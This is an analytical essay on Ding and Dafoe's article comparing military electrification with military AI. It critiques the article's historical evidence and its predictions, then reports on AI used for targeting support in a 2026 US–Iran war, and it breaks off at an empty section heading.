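# Ding and Dafoe's "Engines of Power": electricity as a historical analogy for military AI

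## What does the article argue, and where does the theory come from?

*Engines of power* (2023) is an article by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe about how electricity changed armed forces in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and what that history suggests about artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that electricity altered military power through many uses, that the change took decades, and that armed forces backed by a strong civilian electrical industry gained the most. Ding and Dafoe think AI will plausibly follow the same course.

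Ding and Dafoe posted a first version, *Engines of Power* (2021), as a preprint, a paper made public before journal review. Ding was then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, where Dafoe directed a research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The *European Journal of International Security* received the manuscript in February 2022, accepted a revised version that December and published it online on 7 February 2023. By then Ding taught at George Washington University and Dafoe headed long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind. The argument is the same in both versions, but the preprint has more examples and names the central claim the "industrial dependency hypothesis", a label Ding and Dafoe later dropped.

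Ding and Dafoe start from the slogan "AI is the new electricity". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, popularised it in a 2017 speech at Stanford, and their Google search for the exact phrase in January 2020 returned about 37,000 hits. Scholars of military affairs repeated the comparison too, but they mostly studied single weapons, such as the nuclear bomb or the aircraft carrier. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck had collected sixty cases of military innovation from 73 books and articles, and electricity was not among them. In JSTOR, a database of scholarly journals, 262 of the 365 articles that used the term "general purpose technology" came from economics and only 33 from political science and international relations.

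Horowitz recognized part of this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he called AI an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a submarine. He noted that most research dealt with mature technologies or finished military innovations. He extended his own theory of such innovations to cover AI, whereas Ding and Dafoe drew on the work of economists.

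### General-purpose technologies

Economists call the few inventions that change nearly every industry general-purpose technologies. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and computing. Ding and Dafoe take their definition mainly from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who called such technologies "engines of growth" in 1995, and from Richard Lipsey and his co-authors. A technology qualifies if it has great potential for continual improvement, becomes pervasive, and has strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning that its full benefits come only when those technologies change as well.

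Pervasiveness depends on both the range and the variety of a technology's uses. Lipsey and his co-authors define range as how many industries and people use it, and variety as how many different jobs it does. A screw has a very wide range, since almost every industry fastens things together, but it does only one job. A computer does many, including storing records, calculating statistics and playing films.

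Complementarity explains why the gains come late. The usual example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory of the 1880s had one central engine that turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Replacing the engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts and belts saved very little energy. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, so someone who valued electricity in 1890 as a cheaper way to turn the same shaft would have missed most of its value. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change in manufacturing from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the increase in output per unit of capital and labour. These gains required better machine tools, central power stations with steam turbines, and new factory layouts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges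 in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, about four decades after the first industrial dynamos (electric generators).

Many important inventions fail the test. Aircraft engines kept improving and combined well with other technologies, but Ding and Dafoe exclude them because their uses are so limited. As a rough linguistic check, they note that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines. Nuclear fission disrupted strategy in ways that nobody foresaw, but it had few military applications. Ding and Dafoe mention only nuclear weapons, and adding reactors for ships and submarines hardly changes the conclusion.

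The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. In a footnote to the preprint, Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that generality is a matter of degree. They also acknowledge that one economist, Vernon Ruttan, counts aircraft as a general-purpose technology, although a survey of lists of these technologies found no other that did. Whether a technology qualifies also depends a good deal on how broadly one describes it. The piston engine in a wartime aircraft, for example, was an internal combustion engine, a type that also powered lorries, tanks and tractors.

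### From economies to armed forces

The economists behind the concept wanted to explain growth, so Ding and Dafoe adapt it to war. They follow electricity across military branches and divisions instead of industries. In place of productivity, they look at military effectiveness, which they define, following the historian Allan Millett and his co-authors, as "the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power". They then check that the criteria still hold in a military setting. Computers meet the criteria, since they kept improving after armed forces adopted them, forced structural changes, and were used in logistics, battle simulation and weapons control.

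The theory fits militaries imperfectly, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. Firms compete in a market, whereas military branches nominally share a mission and draw most of their money from one budget, and fighting power is much harder to measure than output. Ding and Dafoe do not work out how the lack of a market affects the speed of adoption. A peacetime navy could well take longer to adopt a new technology, because it is not under the pressure felt by a manufacturer who kept using belts and shafts and risked losing customers to one who had replaced them. On the other hand, a ministry can order a change across a whole service, while a market has no central authority that could do so.

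Ding and Dafoe's translation of the theory produces a concept they call the general-purpose military transformation, which is the broad, delayed and partly indirect way a general-purpose technology changes military effectiveness.

A general-purpose technology has a broad effect on armed forces because it gives rise to many separate military innovations. The computer's ability to process large amounts of data affects targeting, supply and codebreaking, and its effect on an armed force is the sum of all such uses, including routine ones like working out a unit's budget. This breadth makes the effects very hard to forecast. People first used steam engines only to pump water out of mines, and in the late 1940s a US Department of Commerce survey put the entire country's need for mainframe computers at about one hundred.

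The indirect part runs through the civilian economy, where a general-purpose technology raises industrial productivity and with it a country's capacity to produce arms. Most inventions have too small an effect to do this. Robert Fogel estimated that even the railways made no overwhelming contribution to what the American economy could produce. An older idea, the "revolution in military affairs", refers to a sudden change in how wars are fought. Ding and Dafoe separate their idea from it because most of the changes usually listed as such revolutions had little effect on industry.

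Ding and Dafoe rely on the political scientist Michael Beckley for the link between the economy and military effectiveness. He analysed hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies had more effective armed forces, regardless of the size of their economies. He reasoned that productive countries get better weapons and better military organisation out of the same wealth. Beckley measured economic development in general, so his result supports only the last step of the argument, that productivity helps in war. The evidence for the earlier step, that electricity or computing raises productivity, has to come from economic historians.

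Ding and Dafoe also group Beckley's finding, which is about how well a military converts resources into fighting power, with mass production, which mostly increases quantity. If military effectiveness means the conversion of given resources, a factory that uses electricity to build more aircraft adds resources but may not improve effectiveness. A reader should keep conversion and quantity apart when judging the evidence.

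Armed forces face the same delay as factories because they too need complementary innovations, reorganisation and trained people. Even the industry a technology was meant for can be slow to adopt it. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, developed semiconductors largely for telecommunications, but the telephone industry took much longer to use them than the makers of computers and hearing aids, who did so within a decade of the transistor's invention. Ding and Dafoe expect the most consequential military effects only after a similarly long delay. They also have to decide when such a transformation ends, because a modern guided missile could be traced back to the first dynamo. They choose to end it when the technology has spread across a wide range of military applications, which for electricity means the Second World War, and they credit later precision weapons to the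 transistor.

### Which armed forces gain most

"Engines of Power" argues that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces broadly, and that its gains are indirect and delayed. Its claim about who benefits is more contentious.

Ding and Dafoe argue that electrical technology improves mainly in civilian firms. A civilian economy has many more uses for electricity than an army does, so most of the money, talent and practical knowledge collects there. Armed forces therefore have to draw on civilian industry. They compete with private employers for engineers, and they do better to accept commercial technical standards than to maintain their own. Earlier explanations of why some forces adopt an innovation and others do not, such as culture, money or tactical need, apply to one innovation at a time. A navy might welcome searchlights but resist radio, for example. A strong industrial base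 helps with all such innovations. Ding and Dafoe therefore propose the industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology gives the greater advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology.

The claim is narrower than the familiar one that rich countries fight better. It should hold even among developed countries, because they differ considerably in how widely they adopt the same technology. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan in 2000–05, decades after the first personal computers. In the preprint, they attribute much of America's lead in computing to its universities, which adapted better to the demand for new skills.

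Ruttan and others have shown that military funding supported several general-purpose technologies in their early years, which might suggest that the civilian economy depends on the military for these technologies rather than the reverse. Ding and Dafoe accept the history but reply that steam and electricity began commercially, and that the civilian economy usually drives a technology's development after the incubation period anyway. They consider nuclear power different because a country can keep a formidable nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

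Ding and Dafoe's opponents expect a levelling effect, in which commercially driven technologies spread quickly between countries and narrow military gaps. One of them, Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics at Tufts University, argues in *Technological change and international relations* (2019) that a technology's effects on world politics depend on its nature and on how far the public sector drives it. He contrasts general-purpose technologies, which have low fixed costs and private developers, with "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which are expensive and run by governments. Ding and Dafoe quote his conclusion that "general purpose tech has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech".

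Horowitz reached a similar but conditional view of AI. If commercial firms keep driving the field and military algorithms stay close to civilian ones, advances "are likely to diffuse more rapidly to militaries around the world", and the gap between the United States and China, among others, could narrow. He argues that the profit motive leads companies in many countries to copy one another, and that although training an algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, the finished software runs on much less and spreads easily. He cites nineteenth-century railways as a precedent. Merchants wanted fast freight, so dense networks were built around the world, and no army could keep a lasting lead in railways.

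Horowitz heavily qualified the idea that AI would level the military playing field. He thought computing power might become so expensive that only the wealthiest countries and companies could afford the best systems. The most important military uses, such as an algorithm that coordinates an entire battle, might have no civilian counterpart. Armed forces also need more protection against hacking and deception than most businesses do. If military AI proved to be this specialised, Horowitz expected upheaval among the leading powers but no "broader leveling of the military playing field". In either case, he thought that how armed forces organised themselves to use AI would matter more than whether they had it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but saw it mainly as a way to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield. Ding and Dafoe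 record some of these reservations in a footnote, and in the preprint they call his assessment careful.

Both sides start from the fact that private firms lead, but they draw opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about what counts as having a technology. Ding and Dafoe don't count buying a single dynamo as adoption, because a navy can own one without changing anything else. Both sides could be right to the extent that devices can spread quickly between countries while each armed force takes decades to use them properly. The remaining dispute is over what holds the laggards back. Horowitz looks mainly at the armed forces' own habits and promotion rules, which he fears will trouble the leading powers most. Ding and Dafoe look at civilian industry, and they test their view by comparing British and Russian forces before and during the First World War, with submarines as the contrasting technology.

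Ding and Dafoe write that a general-purpose technology will reinforce the existing military balance if the countries with strong armed forces are also the ones that can draw on a robust civilian sector in that technology. They thank an anonymous reviewer for help with this point. Without the condition, the theory would seem to imply that today's leading military powers will stay ahead. A leading power should expect to lose ground if a rival has the better civilian industry, or if its own firms will not work with its armed forces.

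### Drezner's objections and Ding's reply

Drezner returned to the subject in October 2025, in a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy* that reviewed Ding's 2024 book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). In the book, Ding argues that some countries overtake others economically because general-purpose technologies spread faster through their economies. The book is not mainly about armed forces. Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he was most focused on economic power, which he called the most fungible kind. But the book and the article with Dafoe both use the concept of a general-purpose technology and describe a long delay before it has its full effect, so some of what Drezner says about the book also applies to the article.

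Drezner found the book persuasive about the past but doubted it was useful for anything else. He argued that the theory is purely retrospective without a way to tell beforehand which technologies will prove general-purpose. If green technology ended up in more uses than AI, a country would probably need different institutions to spread it. Ding replied that imperfect methods of early identification exist. The researcher Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many technological classes the patents using a given technology's vocabulary fall into. Ding also gave The Wire China a rule of thumb, which is to ask whether AI is changing the car industry more than the car industry is changing AI.

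Economists give Drezner some support here. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* admits that economic models provide little insight into when the next big idea will arrive, although they help explain which firms adopt it afterwards. But Petralia tries only to recognise technologies that people already use, which is easier than predicting one that nobody has invented. His count measures breadth better than complementarity, that is, whether users will have to reorganise before they benefit from the technology. The objection applies to what Ding and Dafoe say about AI, which they call "plausibly" a general purpose technology, but not to their history, since economic historians agree that electricity was one.

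Drezner also complained that long lags leave governments with little to do. If shifts of power begin decades before they show, he argued, even far-sighted politicians have no incentive to act, and the best grand strategy fails when another country spreads the technology faster. Ding replied that the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law on semiconductors and research, are the right kind of long-term investment, "provided they are fully implemented". He added that scholars can at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as shutting out Chinese students who would enlarge the American pool of AI engineers. Beyond that, he wrote, applying the findings is the policymakers' job. The article also involves long lags, so it is open to the same complaint. But the complaint is about how useful the theory is to elected politicians, and the theory could still be true.

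The last objection, that Ding's argument about economies is "devoid of politics", seems the most serious for the article as well. Drezner found no account of policy trade-offs or of who wins and loses when a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, writing in the same roundtable, wanted Ding to say in advance which training institutions work, instead of inferring it from the countries where a technology did spread. Ding agreed that these questions need more research. He suggested that policies to spread a technology widely benefit scattered interests, while a policy favouring one industry benefits a concentrated group that can defend it. He also suggested that decentralised systems of science and education might respond better to new demands for skills.

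The article discusses some politics within the military, describing how senior US Navy officers resisted radio because it threatened their authority aboard ship. It pays much less attention to relations between governments, firms and armed forces. Ding and Dafoe say that armed forces must be "able and willing" to follow civilian development, and that their connection to industry decides who gains. They leave largely unexplained why some countries build that connection and others fail to.

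## Does the history of military electrification support the theory?

Ding and Dafoe test their theory against one main case, the military use of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They chose electricity because economists regard it as the standard example of a general-purpose technology and people often compare AI with it. If the theory is right, electricity should have changed armed forces broadly, slowly and partly through industry, and forces backed by a stronger civilian electrical industry should have gained more. Their evidence comes from trade journals such as *The Electrician*, the writings of officers who worked with electrical equipment, records of men who appealed against conscription, and later histories.

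Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which came into service in the same period and also changed warfare, but had few other uses. A navy's culture, its general competence and the rivalries of the time would have affected both technologies. They reason that any difference in how the two changed the military balance must therefore come from the technologies themselves.

Electricity is a favourable case for the theory because economic historians already knew that it had spread widely and slowly through civilian industry. It spread through armed forces in the same way, so the pattern can extend to military use, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it does.

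### Death rays and searchlights

Many people in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce a weapon that would win wars by itself. An 1889 publication described engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and another in 1896 predicted electric rays of destruction. In 1911 *Technical World* magazine described an imagined war in 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores and guns were as obsolete as the bow and arrow. The idea lasted into the 1930s, when the British Air Ministry heard rumours of a German "death ray" and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a ray unlikely and worked on detecting objects by radio instead, which led to radar.

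Militaries actually used electricity in less dramatic and far more varied ways. The French used searchlights to reveal the Prussian troops besieging Paris in the Franco-Prussian War, and in 1898 all the forts in New York harbour received dynamos to power their searchlights. The US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use in 1905. Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, and during the First World War British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. Britain also broke Germany's diplomatic codes and read the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that helped bring the United States into the war.

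Electricity also changed naval gunnery. The guns of older battleships fired independently. On the dreadnought, a new type of battleship built from 1906, a central station calculated the range with electrical instruments and sent it to the guns. Later, a single trigger could fire them all at once. This central control let heavy guns hit targets at long range.

The evidence is convincing that electricity had broad military effects and that nobody foresaw how broad they would be. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". He also expected electric motors to drive most ships, but almost all ships except submarines ended up with mechanical drive.

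The combined effect of these uses is less clear. The naval historian Arthur Hezlet classed the electric firing of guns, electric lighting and electric power for moving guns and ammunition as "minor uses", slightly better than the alternatives. In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe reply that the effect of a general-purpose technology comes from the accumulation of such improvements, but they don't estimate the total. If radio and fire control account for most of the gain, the effect of electricity on war before 1918 looks more like that of two important innovations than that of many small ones.

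### Electric factories and wartime production

Factories with an electric motor on each machine could standardise their work and expand, which made mass production easier. Britain entered the First World War in August 1914 with 154 aeroplanes, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the United States, the War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centres so that arms factories would have enough. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

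These figures show that modern war needed a great deal of industry and that industry needed electricity. They don't show how many fewer aircraft a less electrified country would have built, since governments also supplied enormous amounts of money and labour. Aircraft totals also don't measure military effectiveness. Ding and Dafoe quote the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who credits the Allied victory partly to an American economy "energized by a 46% increase" in energy use between 1939 and 1944. But his figure combines all fuels with primary electricity, so it doesn't isolate electricity's contribution.

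The dates cause a further difficulty. Ding and Dafoe write that American electrification did not take off until the 1920s, and one of the measures they cite is the share of factory horsepower. But their preprint reports that electric motors rose from just under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55 per cent in 1919, so by that measure electrification took off well before the 1920s. The later date fits productivity better, since David and Wright found that it accelerated only after the First World War. But if the large productivity gains came after 1918, they can't explain the production surge of 1914–18. The Second World War is much better evidence for the indirect effect, although it falls outside Ding and Dafoe's main period of study.

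Economists also disagree about the size of the gains. In a footnote to the preprint, Ding and Dafoe cite a study of electricity use in the manufacturing industries of five countries, in which Ristuccia and Solomou questioned whether it raised productivity. They contrast this with Petralia's work with patents, which found a general boost. In the published article, they call the productivity surge "well documented" and omit the dispute.

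### How long did armed forces take?

Ding and Dafoe measured the delay using two electrical innovations, radio and the electric firing of guns. For each, they looked for the dates when an early and a late adopter introduced it, used it in war and had it in widespread service. The dates are as follows.

| | Radio, navy | Radio, air force | Electric firing, navy | Electric firing, army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
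| Earlier invention it is said to need | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | Alternating-current induction motor, 1886 | Alternating-current induction motor, 1886 |
| Introduced | British fleet, 1900 | Aircraft, 1916–18 | British navy, early 1870s | General Electric's miniguns, 1950s |
| First used in war | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | First World War, with little success | First World War | Vietnam War, 1960s |
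| In widespread use | Royal Navy's "patchy global network", 1914 | German air force, 1938 | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 | US buys 10,000 miniguns, 1960s |

The published article mislabels the third column of this table "Air Force (late)". The entries describe the British navy, and the preprint has the correct label, "Navy (early)".

The dates for electric firing have more serious problems. The British navy introduced it in the early 1870s, more than a decade before the induction motor on which it supposedly depended. The entry for 1914 refers to director firing, the central control of all a ship's guns, which is more advanced than firing one gun by electric current. The army's minigun is different again, a machine gun that uses an electric motor to rotate its barrels. It also falls outside the period, because Ding and Dafoe date the end of the electrical transformation to the Second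 World War.

The air force dates exaggerate the delay. It is counted from 1888, but armed forces had almost no aircraft to put radios in until shortly before the First World War. Germany was also a poor choice for measuring how fast air forces adopted radio, because the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have an air force and it openly rebuilt one only in 1935.

Naval radio did take time to affect military power, but only about as long as the submarine, which Ding and Dafoe say had a relatively quick effect. They count 13 years for the submarine, from 1900, when the US Navy introduced the *Holland*, the first modern submarine, to 1913, when all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. British naval radio took 14 years, from its introduction in 1900 to the network of 1914. Radio looks slower only if one counts from Hertz's experiment in 1888, which makes the delay 26 years. But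 the first electrically propelled submarines appeared in the mid-1880s, and counting from them makes the submarine's delay nearly thirty years. On either count, these dates don't support the claim that general-purpose technologies spread more slowly than others.

Other evidence of delay is stronger. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but resistance from senior officers delayed full integration by about 15 years. As in the factories, the device was available long before the organisation changed to suit it. Some of electricity's most important military uses also came very late. Radar relies on the reflection of radio waves, which Hertz discovered in 1888, but it did not play a central role until the Second World War. Britain created a separate corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

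### What armies took from civilian industry

Armed forces relied on civilian firms for electrical skill. Before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could earn about $100. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of those who became proficient in electricity left the navy for colleges and companies. When the army and navy needed electricians for the war with Spain in 1898, a vice president of General Electric formed a volunteer corps of about a thousand engineers.

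Armies also had to follow civilian technical standards. Before 1898 the US Army used direct current, which flows in one direction, for all its electrical projects. Civilian companies were moving to alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction and is easier to send over long distances. Running a separate system for coastal forts became expensive, and the army eventually accepted the commercial standard.

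Ding and Dafoe add evidence from the Middlesex tribunal in England, which heard more than 8,000 appeals against conscription from 1916 to 1918. Among men who argued that their civilian work served the national interest, electrical workers far outnumbered workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. But Middlesex bordered London and had no great steelworks or naval shipyards, so the ranking might have been very different in Sheffield or Barrow.

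The American evidence shows that an army depends on its country's electrical industry. Under the industrial dependency hypothesis, a stronger industry also gives one army an advantage over another. Testing this requires comparing countries.

### Britain, Russia and Tannenberg

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain, an early leader in military electrification, with Russia. They calculate that Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the war cut off these imports, Russian firms could not replace them.

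The Russian armed forces had tried hard to make up for this weakness. They paid for research, trained scientists, subsidised domestic firms and tested new equipment. They did well in some areas, such as electric mines, which damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. In 1877 Japan sent a delegation to study at the Russian Mine School. Yet the mine specialists were "one of the few such groups in Russia", and their success did not spread to other uses. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the military wanted to electrify and could not do so by its own efforts.

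The most dramatic example is the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, where German forces destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe quote two writers on military communication, George Back and George Thompson, who thought the defeat "was largely due to an almost total lack of signal communication". One of the two Russian armies involved had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines.

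The figure of 25 telephones comes from Jackson's *Tannenberg* (2002), a US Army War College paper that gives a more complicated account of the battle. Two Russian armies invaded East Prussia on either side of a chain of lakes. The Germans destroyed the telegraph lines there as they withdrew, so the Russians relied on radio and sent many orders uncoded. The Germans intercepted the orders and knew where to attack. Jackson considers these intercepts very important but concludes that Tannenberg "was truly won" by German planning before the war, Hindenburg's knowledge of the region, disobedient commanders on both sides, and a Russian advance launched under French pressure before the troops were ready.

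Many of the Russian communication problems also had little to do with the electrical industry. According to Jackson, headquarters did not give every corps complete codes because it feared the Germans would capture them, and many soldiers could not read well enough to use a codebook. A stack of telegrams for the Second Army lay unsent in Warsaw because the army lacked signal staff and labourers as well as cable and equipment. The whole Russian army had only 679 motor vehicles. The Germans also sent uncoded messages, and Jackson thinks they were lucky that the Russians did not intercept them. *The Battle of Tannenberg*, an article on common misconceptions about the battle, attributes the uncoded German messages to lack of time and the Russian ones to a shortage of codebooks and trained staff. It also describes Russia's technical arms as especially good, with plentiful artillery and 244 military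 aircraft.

Tannenberg did not decide the war in the east either. 1914-1918-Online's *Advance of Russian Forces in East Prussia* puts Russian losses at around 120,000 men, 95,000 of them prisoners, but notes that the other Russian army stayed in the province until the autumn. Poor communications made the defeat worse, but the battle is weak evidence that a country's electrical industry decides who wins.

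The comparison is also uneven because most of the British successes were at sea and the Russian failure was on land. The British Army did not begin the war with excellent communications. Bruton (2014), in *Communication Technology*, describes its wireless sets as "very basic" and says the Germans easily intercepted its wireless and telephone messages. The army improved, and Hall, in *Technological Adaptation in a Global Conflict*, judges it "remarkably successful" at adapting its communications to campaigns beyond the Western Front. In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that their comparison with Russia covers only communications, but add that Britain was also ahead in electric fire control.

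### What the submarine comparison can rule out

Russia was poorer than Britain, so its army might have lagged in electricity for the same reasons that it lacked lorries and literate soldiers. Ding and Dafoe argue that if Russia kept up with Britain in submarines, general poverty or a military culture hostile to new technology is less likely to explain its failure with electricity.

Ding and Dafoe present good evidence that Russia was competent with submarines. Its navy had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and in 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, Russia's *Bars*-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there in total. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

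These numbers don't show how the two submarine forces compared. Ding and Dafoe give no British total to compare with the 18 Russian boats. The British submarines in the Baltic were a small detachment far from home, and sinkings also depend on how many boats were at sea, for how long, and how many targets they met. There is also no common scale for comparing a gap in merchant ships sunk with a gap in radio equipment. The claim that Russia was closer to Britain in submarines is therefore a plausible judgement rather than an established fact.

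Submarines were also partly an electrical technology. Under water, where its diesel engine has no air, a diesel-electric boat runs on batteries and electric motors. Ding and Dafoe note in the preprint that better batteries made submarines an application of electricity. In both versions, they acknowledge that dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines was one of the main shortcomings of Russian submarines. This supports their view that a weak electrical industry hurt Russia, but it makes the submarine a poor control, because the same weakness affected both sides of the comparison.

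Even a comparison with a technology entirely separate from electricity could not show whether Russia's problem was a weak electrical industry or a weak economy. Ding and Dafoe explain Russia's success with submarines by saying that they needed a fairly small group of people skilled in one type of machinery, while electrification needed skills throughout the armed forces. That is reasonable, but it would be equally true of a country short of every kind of engineer, which could assign its few good engineers to submarines and still lack the thousands needed to electrify an army. The comparison does make it less likely that Russian officers simply disliked new technology.

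### Britain's own electrical industry

A better test would compare countries that were about equally developed but had electrical industries of different strength. Britain, Germany and the United States come close to this, and Britain is an awkward case for the theory. Kennedy and Delargy, in *The False Start*, show that British electrification fell behind in the 1880s. Investors put an unprecedented £2.2 million into 39 electrical ventures in 1882, but the largest company paid out its cash as a special dividend and its share price collapsed. British electrical engineering firms struggled to raise money for years afterwards, while American and German firms developed new uses for electricity and lowered its cost. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that British electrical engineering was technologically backward by international standards by 1888, and they find that electricity's high prices and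 limited uses persisted into the 1920s.

The evidence on radio doesn't fit well with the idea that industrial strength decided which armed forces led in electrification, since that would have put the American and German forces ahead of the British. The US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio properly, even though the country had one of the world's best electrical industries. According to *Communications Telephone*, a page on the German army of 1914, the army's supreme headquarters had one radio and its army corps had none. This is far from a full comparison, since Germany may have led in other electrical equipment, and the British Army was no model either. But it suggests that once a country has a reasonably good electrical industry, the willingness of its armed forces to reorganise may matter more than further industrial strength.

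Alternatively, Britain's industrial base may have been stronger than the record of its own companies suggests. British Thomson-Houston, for example, began in 1896 as a subsidiary of the American company General Electric, but its works were at Rugby. Science Museum Group's *British Thomson-Houston Co Ltd* describes marine apparatus for the navy as the company's most significant contribution to the First World War. Britain could therefore use foreign technology made in a factory on its own soil, whereas Russia lost the parts it had imported. On this reading, a country needs secure access to factories and skilled workers more than ownership of the leading companies.

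Ding and Dafoe acknowledge "the limitations of a single case" and say that military effects are harder to measure than economic ones. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory, which is a fair description of the evidence that electricity had broad uses and that armed forces relied on civilian skill. Supporting their stronger claim, that the industrial base separates even developed countries, would require comparing Britain, Germany and the United States, which they did not do.

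## What does the theory predict for AI, and how do the predictions stand in late 2026?

Ding and Dafoe end their article by drawing five main predictions about AI from the theory. AI will matter more for communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics than for weapons. Its full military effect may not come until around the 2050s. Early forecasts of its military uses will be poor. A wide base of AI engineers will help armed forces more than a few star researchers will. AI could reinforce the existing military balance if the leading armed forces have stronger ties to civilian AI than their challengers do.

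Ding and Dafoe add that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously, and that military competition may work differently today than in the late nineteenth century. When they published in 2023, they had little wartime evidence for testing their predictions. Since then, the United States has used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a war with Iran, and Ukraine has put AI into drones.

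### Where the 2050s come from

Ding and Dafoe count about four decades from the dynamo and the light bulb to the 1920s, when they say American electrification took off. The current wave of AI started in the early 2010s with breakthroughs in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A lag of the same length would put AI's takeoff in the early 2050s.

Small changes in the assumptions change this date a lot. The table uses 2012 as the start of deep learning and 1920 as the start of the American take-off.

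| What one counts | Delay | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Dafoe's four decades | 40 years | 2052 |
| From the dynamo of 1866 to 1920 | 54 years | 2066 |
| From the electrical transformer of 1886 to 1920 | 34 years | 2046 |
| From about 1880 to the end of the Second World War | 65 years | 2077 |
| Four decades, but starting with ChatGPT in 2022 | 40 years | 2062 |
| Half of Ding and Dafoe's delay | 20 years | 2032 |

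The date of 2077 arguably fits the theory best. Ding and Dafoe date the end of electricity's military transformation to the Second World War, but for AI they use the delay seen in civilian industry and don't explain why.

However, a footnote to the article cites evidence from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that new general-purpose technologies have come to raise productivity sooner than earlier ones did. If the delay has halved, AI's full effect would come around 2032. Ding and Dafoe criticise other writers for expecting AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years, but those writers published in 2017 and 2018, so 2032 falls within their range. The disagreement therefore depends on how much the delay has shrunk, which the footnote does not specify.

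The calculation is best read as a claim that the change will take decades. Events up to late 2026 could not confirm the date, but if a major armed force reorganised itself around AI in the next few years, that would be strong evidence against it.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports an intelligence official's figures for how much Maven sped up targeting. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised the number of targets processed per day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

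Recent military use supports the prediction about where AI will matter most, at least for intelligence and decision support. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), the political scientist Jon Lindsay explains that Maven picks out possible targets and Claude helps planners sort and rank them, while people make the decisions. He finds that many military uses of AI, including those in recent Middle Eastern wars, are decision support of this kind rather than weapons. The evidence on logistics is thinner. Steckler lists it among current uses but doesn't say how much AI improves it.

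The figures also suggest that finding targets no longer limited the campaign. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, while Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, enough to get through all 13,000 in under three days. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since commanders may reject a target that the system has processed. But according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed.

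Steckler concludes that AI made the air strikes faster and more numerous but did not change how America fights. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting". Both claims can be true because the United States put AI at the centre of a familiar kind of air campaign. Factories did much the same when they replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts.

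The failure to defeat Iran is weaker evidence that AI has not yet transformed war. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats it as one more failure of strategic air power, which had disappointed its supporters long before AI. An armed force can become much better at turning resources into fighting power and still fail if it pursues a goal that bombing cannot achieve.

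Ding and Dafoe also expect AI to help armed forces indirectly by making factories more efficient. There is little sign of this yet. Steckler reports that American manufacturing output remains below its 2022 level, and that builders of unmanned ships now compete with AI data centres for the same engines.

### Eight barriers to adoption

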